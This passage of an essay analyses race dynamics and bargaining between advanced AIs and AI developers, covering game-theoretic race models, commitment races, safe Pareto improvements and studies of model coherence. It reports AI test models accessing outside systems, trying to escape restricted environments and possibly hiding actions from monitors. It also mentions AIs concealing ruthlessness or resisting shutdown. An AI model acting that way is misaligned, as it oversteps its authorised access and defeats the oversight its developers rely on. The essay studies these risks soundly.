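Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because it gets s instead of s(1 − e) on average. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases the cut costs it ε. The gain and the cost balance when

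s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, both take every precaution. With four such teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the winner causes a disaster half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability or everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
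|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always at least as safe as knowledge in this model. A team that discovers it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. When enmity is low, however, knowing rivals' capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own, as in the last row.

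This complicates the optimistic view that superintelligences will keep the peace by sharing information. Although proof of strength can prevent a war over territory, competitors in a race can become more reckless when they learn that a rival is close behind. However, the model leaves out agreements between competitors, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make these harder to reach.

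### Whether states would rather hold back

A party that loses the race for 100 misses out only on the prize, but a state might fear far worse from a rival that won a race to superintelligence. Those who want the United States to race argue that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, so the country can't risk coming second.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that assumption and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. Rivals might go to war to stop the project. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race, like Goldstein's choice between limited and total war, is a trust dilemma in which each side wants to hold back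 only if it expects the other to.

The race for 100 becomes a trust dilemma if the penalty for losing is large enough. Let L be 150, and suppose the loser suffers a further loss of 100 if either party was hasty. Against a careful rival, care is worth 50 and haste is worth 72 − 30 − 8 = 34. Against a hasty rival, care is worth 8 − 30 − 72 = −94 and haste is worth 30 − 60 − 30 = −60. Each party now does best by matching the other. Care is the better choice only if a party is more than 68% sure that its rival will be careful.

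Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work with far less trust. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the other side holds back with probability t, the expected value of restraint is 10t and that of racing is 2t + (1 − t), so restraint is better whenever t is above one ninth.

They argue that states need less trust in each other as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with mutual racing, but that isn't always true. The trust required depends on how much a state would lose by being the only one to hold back, compared with how much it would lose by being the only one to race. Holding back alone could mean a huge loss if a rival's victory means subjugation. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that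 China will build one if the United States doesn't. It regards both outcomes as equally bad, so it builds.

In that example, inspections that cut the 20% to 5% would make restraint the better choice. Katzke and Futerman think such inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would be hard to hide and easier to distinguish from civilian work than most military AI. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers could train such a system across many sites or with much less computing power.

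### Making defeat less frightening

Another approach is to make losing the race less dangerous. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could persuade rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The United States would still be free to build the AI. Patell and Guest mainly want to prevent rivals from starting a war to stop the project, but they note that fear for their survival could also lead rivals to develop AI recklessly.

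In the last example, suppose the leading state and its rival could each credibly promise that the other would lose only 10 from defeat, instead of 100. Against a hasty opponent, care would then be worth 8 − 30 − 7.2 = −29.2 and haste 30 − 60 − 3 = −33. Care would be the better choice whatever the other side did, so neither would need to trust the other to be careful.

A government would find it hard to convince rivals that it will keep a promise not to dominate them. It could stake its reputation on the promise, but a government that stood to gain 1,000 from domination and lose 100 in reputation would make the same promise and break it later. Patell and Guest add that a government's leaders and aims can change. Rivals might believe the current president and still fear the next one, or fear how great power would change either of them.

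For these reasons, they also look for ways to make domination difficult or impossible, such as hardware that prevents an AI from having certain capabilities. They admit that some of the more effective methods need technology that doesn't exist yet.

Partial reassurance may be enough to dissuade a rival from war. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The overall risk of destruction is 12.5%. If promises and safeguards reduce the last probability to 20%, the overall risk falls to 5%, which might not justify a war.

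### When ruthless AIs outcompete careful ones

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition could produce ruthless AIs even if most AIs would prefer to be careful. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three, because companies will adapt them to different jobs and copy the most successful ones.

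One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it. Hendrycks calls such an AI selfish because it spreads at others' expense, whether or not it intends to.

Ruthless AIs could come to outnumber careful ones with only a small advantage in growth. Suppose careful AIs grow in number by 10% each generation and ruthless ones by 20%. If ruthless AIs start as 1% of the population, they will be the majority after 53 generations. That many human generations would take more than a thousand years, but AIs might go through them very quickly. An individual AI could refuse to become ruthless, but that would only leave more room for the others.

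The main objection is that people choose which AIs to copy. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, point out that dog breeding also meets Hendrycks's three conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs. When a dog attacks people, its owner often kills it or stops it from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks's conclusion applies only to blind selection, and that AI development is more like domestication. They accept that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AIs.

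Commercial competition can reward caution. Air travel became much safer while airlines were competing for passengers, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. But passengers bear much of the risk of the airline they choose, whereas a company that buys a ruthless AI may get the profits while other people suffer the harm. Airlines could also learn from each crash, which would be impossible after a disaster that killed everyone.

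An AI that understood what its developers wanted might hide its ruthlessness. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them, so hiding them doesn't explain where they came from. They are right, but almost any goal could give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, an argument they set aside as outside the scope of their paper.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people control how AIs reproduce, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in an open environment. Boudry agrees with them that the danger would be grave if AIs reproduced without human supervision, but argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that ecosystem selection is further away than they suggest. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary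 principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious harm. That principle gives a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that the danger is close.

Boudry and Friederich also expect superintelligent AIs to plan their own evolution instead of submitting to a blind process. A single dominant AI probably could do this. If several were competing, each could design its own successor but couldn't decide whose successor would win.

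### What AI developers did in 2026

The companies building AI are already in a race of this kind. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic both reported incidents in 2026 in which test versions of their AIs had accessed other organisations' systems online. Both have said it would make sense to pace development, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

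OpenAI did slow down several times. In August, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in its next model, Astra. It paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Later that month it canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

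But OpenAI soon sped up again. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), after cutting off the models' internet access and fixing flaws that its AI agents had found while trying to break out of their restricted environments. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version and days before Anthropic was due to list on the stock market.

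These events count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no competitor ever holds back alone. Bloomberg describes the two companies as "locked in a heated battle", yet OpenAI withheld a product it could have sold. The events also give some support to the comparison with dog breeding, since OpenAI rejected a model partly because it didn't reliably stick to what it was authorised to do.

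A short pause is weak evidence that a company would accept a large sacrifice. Suppose a pause lowers a company's chance of winning from 50% to 49% but removes a 2% chance of disaster. Either way, the company has a 49% chance of winning without a disaster, so it should pause however small L, its loss from a disaster, is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its lead also takes some precautions, but only as many as the lead allows. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to pause, because many customers don't want an AI that exceeds its instructions.

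The episode also shows how hard it is to check a rival's precautions. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the reviewers hadn't verified this. A competitor with less access than the reviewers would know even less about OpenAI's precautions. The flaw also weakens the breeding argument, because developers can't reject behaviour they don't see.

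Companies are an imperfect guide to what superintelligent agents would do. A company has managers, staff and investors with different interests, and its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Customers, courts and governments can punish it for causing harm, which gives it more to lose. A superintelligence beyond human control wouldn't face that pressure. But two superintelligences might be able to inspect each other and make binding commitments to slow down, which would let them escape a race that companies can't.

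OpenAI and Anthropic show that agents can worry about a danger, say so publicly and still keep competing. But OpenAI's pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent caution, at least when a small incident warns of a larger one. A superintelligence racing against another might get no such warning.

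## How early commitments can lock rational agents into disaster

Two superintelligences that can make binding promises could settle disputes that states would fight over, but they could also use that ability against each other. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out the window leaves the other driver no sensible choice but to swerve. If both drivers do this at the same moment, neither can swerve and they crash.

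*The Commitment Races problem* (2019), a post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that AIs could do the same with far higher stakes.

### Why an agent would commit too early

Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their situation came about. Such an agent makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it has a reputation to protect, because resisting would leave it worse off. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms to the other.

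An agent can commit "first" without acting earlier in time, because the order depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits. If an agent works out that its rival is committed to demanding most of a prize, it will settle for the rest, so it may prefer not to work this out. It can instead commit before thinking much about the rival, and hope that the rival learns of the commitment and gives way.

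Both agents would do better if they both thought for longer. Kokotajlo accepts that an agent will weigh the benefits of thinking more against those of committing early, but he expects it to commit too soon. The agent may then be much less wise when it makes the commitment than when it has to carry it out. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't bind herself to do it, but an AI that can rewrite its own code might be able to.

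One objection is that people rarely carry out brutal threats. Kokotajlo replies that AIs may be able to make more believable threats than people can, and that some AIs will be harder to retaliate against. An AI that doesn't expect to meet many others as powerful as itself also has less reason to protect its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

### Two demands that don't fit together

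Suppose two agents have 100 to split, and each binds itself to demand either 60 or 40 before it can see the other's choice. If one demands 60 and the other 40, both get what they asked for. If both demand 40, each gets 40 and 20 goes unused. If both demand 60, they go to war and end up with nothing.

If an agent thinks the other will demand 40 with probability p, demanding 60 has an expected value of 60p, while demanding 40 is worth 40. Demanding 60 is better whenever p is above two thirds. An agent that puts p at 0.8 expects 48 from demanding 60, so it makes that demand. If both agents believe this about each other, they both demand 60 and destroy everything, even though each maximised expected utility given its beliefs.

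Accurate beliefs wouldn't remove the danger. The game has two equilibria in which the agents' demands are compatible, and each agent prefers a different one. Game theorists call the problem of settling on one of them equilibrium selection. In a third equilibrium, each agent demands 60 with probability one third. Each knows the exact probability that the other will demand 60, but they still go to war one time in nine.

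Even if the agents could also demand 50, they might not settle on an even split, because agents can disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks a side is bullying if it demands more than its share under the Nash bargaining solution, the split with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have had. When they meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war.

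For example, suppose A can use all 100 units of a resource but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because that split maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side two thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A is committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 units between them, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

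Conditional commitments don't automatically solve this. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) considers an agent that promises to demand 60 unless its rival has made an incompatible commitment. A rival that expects this can demand 60 and get it, so the agent may prefer to make its own demand unconditional.

Reading each other's source code may not help either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Each expects the other to submit a program that gives way to stubborn opponents, so both submit stubborn programs and the meeting never happens.

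### Whether there is any hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents have plenty of time to think because a rival's commitment can influence an agent only once the agent sees it by simulating the rival. On this view, the agent can work out a sensible demand before running the simulation. The post is about superintelligences too far apart to deal with each other except through simulations. It doesn't imply that people would be safe, since its author expects an ASI facing humanity to take whatever it wants.

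The post also proposes penalties that depend on how incompatible the demands are. Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie. Each has committed to destroy whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The first part brings both down to 49%. Each is then 2 points short, so each destroys another point, which leaves both 3 points short, and so on until each has 47%. If both demand d%, where d is between 50 and about 67, each ends up with (200 − 3d)%. Two demands of 60% would leave each agent with 20% instead of nothing.

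The post's author soon found a flaw in the claim that there is no hurry. An opponent might turn itself into a "rock with an ultimatum", which makes one demand and can't respond to anything. An agent could adopt a policy of yielding to such rocks, but only if they became rocks without knowing about the policy. This saves the agent from pointless fights without tempting anyone to become a rock, because anyone who knew about the policy wouldn't benefit from it. But if many agents adopt it, those that rushed into an ultimatum without thinking will win. The author conceded that the race might start again, but still thought the penalties could stop a small overlap from escalating.

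A commenter on the post suggests refusing unfair demands even from a rock, to discourage agents from becoming one. Suppose B thinks 50 is fair and accepts a demand of 60 only 80% of the time. Demanding 60 then gets the other side 48 on average, so it would do better to ask for 50.

This deters a bully who foresees the refusal, but it works badly when the two sides disagree about fairness. In the earlier example, A sincerely thinks its fair share is 67. To keep A from expecting more than 50, B would have to refuse at least a quarter of the time, so two agents with defensible standards would fight at least that often.

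### Whether updateless agents escape the problem

An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best given its original beliefs, whatever it learns later. Suppose someone who can reliably predict your choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $20. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = $40. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $20 and gains nothing, but an updateless agent pays anyway.

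Some people think updateless agents have no need to race to make commitments. An updateless agent won't give in to a threat if giving in looked like a bad policy from the start, so a rival that understands this has little to gain by threatening it. But DiGiovanni treats the decision to follow an updateless theory as a commitment in itself. Kokotajlo likewise compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and he thinks agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible, which is when they know least.

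In the earlier example, an agent thinks its rival will demand 40 with probability 0.8. A plan to demand 60 whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48. A flexible plan, to demand 60 but settle for 40 if the rival has committed to 60, would be worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 if it had no effect on the rival. But a rival that foresees the flexibility may exploit it by demanding 60. If the flexible plan raises the chance of that demand from 20% to r, the plan is worth 60 − 20r, which is less than 48 when r is above 60%.

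An updateless agent that expects this much exploitation chooses the stubborn plan and sticks to it even when it meets another agent that has done the same. Both then lose everything. An ordinary agent that learned of its rival's commitment in time would have taken 40.

Updateless agents can avoid such clashes if they start with similar enough beliefs about one another and about what is fair. Optimists expect superintelligences to have such beliefs, or at least to notice where they are ignorant and plan in ways that leave room to learn. They may be right, but being updateless doesn't guarantee this, and greater intelligence might not either, since each agent's rivals would also be more intelligent and harder to predict. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit to anything.

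### Making a clash less costly

Agents that can't rule out a clash might still agree beforehand to make it less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves each party at least as well off, however the original game would have gone.

One example is a surrogate goal, which Oesterheld proposed in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent builds a successor that minds something harmless, such as someone smashing a worthless vase, slightly more than an attack on what the agent values. An enemy then does better by threatening the vase. The successor concedes as much as it would have under the original threat, but if talks fail, the agent loses only a vase. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents built on large language models (LLMs) in *Implementing surrogate goals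 for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study a different kind of improvement, using programs that renegotiate. Each agent's program has a default demand. If the defaults clash and both programs can renegotiate, they search for an outcome that both agents prefer to the clash. If they can't settle on one, they carry out the defaults.

In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a joint successor. One demands half the say. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If they renegotiate, they can fall back on a struggle for control without the device, which both would prefer, but people caught up in the struggle might still die.

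The AIs could also disagree about which improvement to choose, which would bring back the original problem. To reduce this risk, each program lists the outcomes it would accept, and the two pick one that is on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, agents have no reason to avoid lists that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. Each agent's minimum is its lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes, meaning those in which nobody could gain without someone else losing.

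In the split of 100, the efficient outcomes are 60–40, 40–60 and lotteries between them, so each agent gets at least 40 even if both demand 60. An agent can safely offer its rival 40, because the rival could have got that much anyway by giving in.

The guarantee is weaker when more splits are possible. If the agents could divide the 100 in any way, one efficient outcome would give everything to the rival, so the guaranteed minimum would be zero. A minimum of zero still helps if war is worse than surrender. The proof also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and don't expect to be punished for their willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni adds in the agenda that the 2025 paper's method offers the fallback too freely, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this.

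### Why a milder clash can invite higher demands

If a clash pays 40 to each agent instead of nothing, the agent's own payoffs become:

| | Rival demands 40 | Rival demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent demands 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Agent demands 60 | 60 | 40 |

Demanding 60 is now at least as good as the alternative, whatever the agent believes about its rival. If both agents demand 60, each gets 40 and the remaining 20 is wasted. Two agents that would otherwise have settled on 60–40 therefore get 80 in total instead of 100.

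Graduated penalties have a milder form of this problem. If a clash pays k to each agent, demanding 60 is better when

p > (40 − k) / (60 − k).

When k is 0, the threshold is two thirds. When k is 20, as it would be with the penalties described above, the threshold is one half. An agent that puts p at 0.6 would demand 40 if k is 0 and 60 if k is 20.

DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. One remedy is to join such an arrangement only if your rival would make the same demand whether or not you joined. This may not be enough, because a rival might demand 60 from everyone if it expects most agents to join, even though it would have demanded 40 had it known in advance that you wouldn't. A stricter rule would require the rival to demand 40 even when it expects most agents to join. DiGiovanni isn't sure whether the stricter rule is necessary.

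Sauerberg and Oesterheld (*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, 2026) avoid the problem by improving the payoffs without changing the players' incentives. The players commit to playing a token version of the game, for instance by writing their moves on paper, and then to turning the result into real actions and payments.

They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which the second driver has an extra option, to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose it, because swerving is always better. But it gives the two drivers a larger total to share, which lets them create a token game with better payoffs:

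| | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the token game, each payoff is halfway between its original value and 5. The drivers get 5 and 3 if the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of its 8. They get an average of −2 each by holding a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and both swerving otherwise. In both games, daring is better only if the other driver is more than five sixths likely to swerve, so an expected utility maximiser has no reason to be bolder in the token game.

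This doesn't work for the split of 100, because 60–40 and 40–60 already use everything. Neither side could gain in those outcomes without the other losing, so the payoffs of 60 and 40 have to stay the same. A proportional change that keeps two different payoffs the same keeps every payoff the same, so a clash would still leave both sides with nothing.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the agents sell an outsider the right to whatever they would have wasted if the token game had been real, and share the price. The agents then always divide the 100 peacefully, but pay the outsider 100 after a clash and 20 after two demands of 40. If each demands 60 with probability one third, the payments are worth (1/9) × 100 + (4/9) × 20 = 20 on average. An outsider who pays 20 for them raises each agent's expected payoff from 40 to 50. Each agent gets its 10 from the sale regardless of what it demands,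 so neither has a reason to change its demand.

The outsider mustn't influence the game. The agents also mustn't commit to their moves before the sale, because they could then raise the price by making waste more likely. Two superintelligences that together controlled everything might have no outsider to sell to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on randomly generated games. They found that allowing payments between players made safe improvements available more often, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one.

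Token games may be easier to enforce than renegotiating programs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) shows that some token games need only promises that others can check afterwards, as a court checks whether someone kept a contract.

### Whether agents would use these methods in time

DiGiovanni thinks AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort by people. But an early AI or its developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

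Surrogate goals may also work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first can expect later threats to target the vase, which it doesn't yet care about, so it may demand more. Caring about the vase first would give it something to lose if talks fail, and so less reason to raise its demands.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the agenda, plans to test whether AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run such tests. The agenda reports, from anecdotal evidence, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when given a lot of background material. Later models may do better, but an AI might be able to make binding commitments before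 it can reason well about which ones to make.

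## Whether more intelligent agents make more consistent choices

Optimists and sceptics both tend to assume that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility. Optimists rely on this assumption because an agent that doesn't know what it wants may miss the best bargain, and sceptics rely on it because an agent whose aims keep changing won't cover the planet with solar panels. The usual argument for it is that an agent with inconsistent preferences would lose things it values, and a superintelligence would be too clever to let that happen.

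### The four axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms. In plain words, and counting gambles as options, they are:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
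- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both gambles. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it would swap B for a gamble between A and C if A were likely enough, and would keep B if C were likely enough.

These axioms make it possible to put numbers on preferences. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then a third outcome has a utility of 0.7 when the agent is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst.

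### How a money pump works

Suppose an agent prefers copper to zinc, zinc to tin, and tin to copper, which breaks transitivity. It will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with copper and pays you $1 to swap it for tin, another $1 to swap the tin for zinc, and a third to swap the zinc for copper. It now has the same copper and $3 less, and you can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

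Many writers on AI have claimed more generally that theorems prove any agent which doesn't maximise expected utility can end up with a sure loss like this. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems they cite proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, doesn't involve exploitation. A commenter on the post offered a short proof that an agent which puts a price on every swap can avoid money pumps only if its preferences aren't circular. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that having non-circular preferences is a much weaker condition than satisfying all four axioms.

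### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your wedding album, and you don't prefer either. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose the egg. If the extra dollar makes no difference, your preferences have a gap, and you can't be an expected utility maximiser.

Gaps may also allow a money pump. You start with the egg and a dollar. Someone offers you the album in exchange for both, and you accept because you don't prefer what you have. They then offer you the egg without the dollar for the album, and you accept again, which leaves you with the egg but a dollar poorer.

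But your preferences didn't require you to make the second trade. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. You gave up the egg with the dollar, so you refuse the egg without it and keep the album. This policy protects you from every money pump of this kind. If you know which trades are coming and can plan ahead, it also never makes you act against your preferences.

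*Why Not Subagents* replies that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to make commitments that fill them. Suppose an agent has two aims it can't weigh against each other, and it refuses any trade that hurts either one. It expects one of two equally likely offers. The first would add 10 to one aim and take 1 from the other, and the second would do the reverse. The agent would refuse both offers, but if it committed in advance to accept whichever came, each aim would gain 4.5 on average. Once committed, it acts as if it could weigh the two aims against each other.

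Thornley replies in the comments under that post that the argument covers only agents that veto trades in this way, and that an agent with gaps could follow a better rule. The commitment in the example also determines only how the agent will treat those two offers, so other gaps may remain.

The dispute matters because people have used the axioms to predict that advanced AIs will seek power and resist being shut down. An agent with a preferential gap between finishing its work and being switched off might not give up even a little to prevent the shutdown. But Thornley's argument shows only that such an agent could avoid exploitation, and developers might still build agents without these gaps.

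### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is just to predict behaviour, but he thinks the case for continuity fails. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid a chance of some terrible outcome, whether that chance was 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. This agent breaks the continuity axiom, but it doesn't suffer a sure loss, because it gets a lower risk for its penny. An agent that refused to accept any extra risk of human extinction, whatever the reward, would break the same axiom.

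Bales also doubts that AIs will avoid every possible money pump. An agent with odd preferences can only be exploited by someone who knows about them, wants to take advantage of them and has the means. Someone without tin, for example, couldn't exploit the metal trader. Perfect consistency also wouldn't protect an agent from lies or threats, so developers might do better to focus on teaching it to spot fraud.

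Computation is another obstacle, as Grace argued. An agent that tracks 30 yes-or-no facts about the world already has more than a billion possible combinations to consider. It can save effort by ignoring some facts, but then it may miss something important.

Organisations can succeed without being fully consistent. In one of Bales's examples, the three members of a company's board vote on options X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the board's preferences are circular although each member's are consistent. Yet companies with boards like this survive in competitive markets.

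Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AIs closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet, though they may not fully maximise it. That seems right, but it offers less assurance about a decision an AI might face only once, such as whether to start a war, because nobody would have had a chance to exploit and correct its inconsistencies.

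### What the axioms leave open

The axioms constrain how preferences fit together but not what they are for, which fits the orthogonality thesis. Bales points out that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. Someone who pays to ride a Ferris wheel also ends up where they started with less money, but we don't call them irrational, because they wanted the ride. Likewise, if the metal trader enjoys swapping metals, its $3 bought something it wanted. So knowing that a superintelligence maximises expected utility doesn't help us predict what it will do unless we also know something about what it values.

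### How language models fail

Experiments can at least show whether more capable AI systems have become more consistent so far. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models tend to make the same mistake every time or a different one each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the model's answers scatter around that average. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

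Suppose three AIs are each supposed to keep the water behind a dam at 100 centimetres:

| Levels the AI chooses | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training goals. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

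The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be partly because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when it gives two answers similar probability.

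The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions but stayed about the same or became slightly less coherent on the hardest ones. In another test, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they could reach it reliably.

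Hägele and colleagues think future AI failures may therefore look more like industrial accidents than like an AI determinedly pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What the measurement can't tell us

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose an old model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and its successor has a bias² of 2 and a variance of 8. Error-incoherence has doubled from 40% to 80%, but total error has fallen from 100 to 10 and variance has fallen by four-fifths.

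RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes this objection using the example of a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias. The model would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never went wrong. RobertM also argues that in most of the paper's experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger, and that the results provide little evidence about superintelligence.

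Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the question was what a model's failures look like, not how many there are. He considers the result about long tasks very robust and the result about model size complicated. He also argues that a failing model with high error-incoherence is less dangerous, because different copies of it are less likely to pursue the same wrong goal. That is reassuring if a catastrophe would require many copies working together, but not if one bad decision would be enough. In another reply, the research team conceded that "coherence" was a confusing label and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

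A more serious limit is that the method needs a right answer to compare with, so it can't easily measure open-ended or hidden goals. The training goal also roughly matched what people wanted in the tasks tested. Hägele and colleagues worry that when the training goal is wrong, it will cause most of the error as models improve, because a better model will pursue the wrong goal more accurately. This happened with the agent that covered all the parkland with factories.

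The models are also old, since the researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, a year before OpenAI paused training over security risks in Astra. Newer models may make fewer mistakes on long tasks, and the mixed results on model size are a poor basis for guessing what kinds of mistakes they will make.

### Preferences that become more orderly with size

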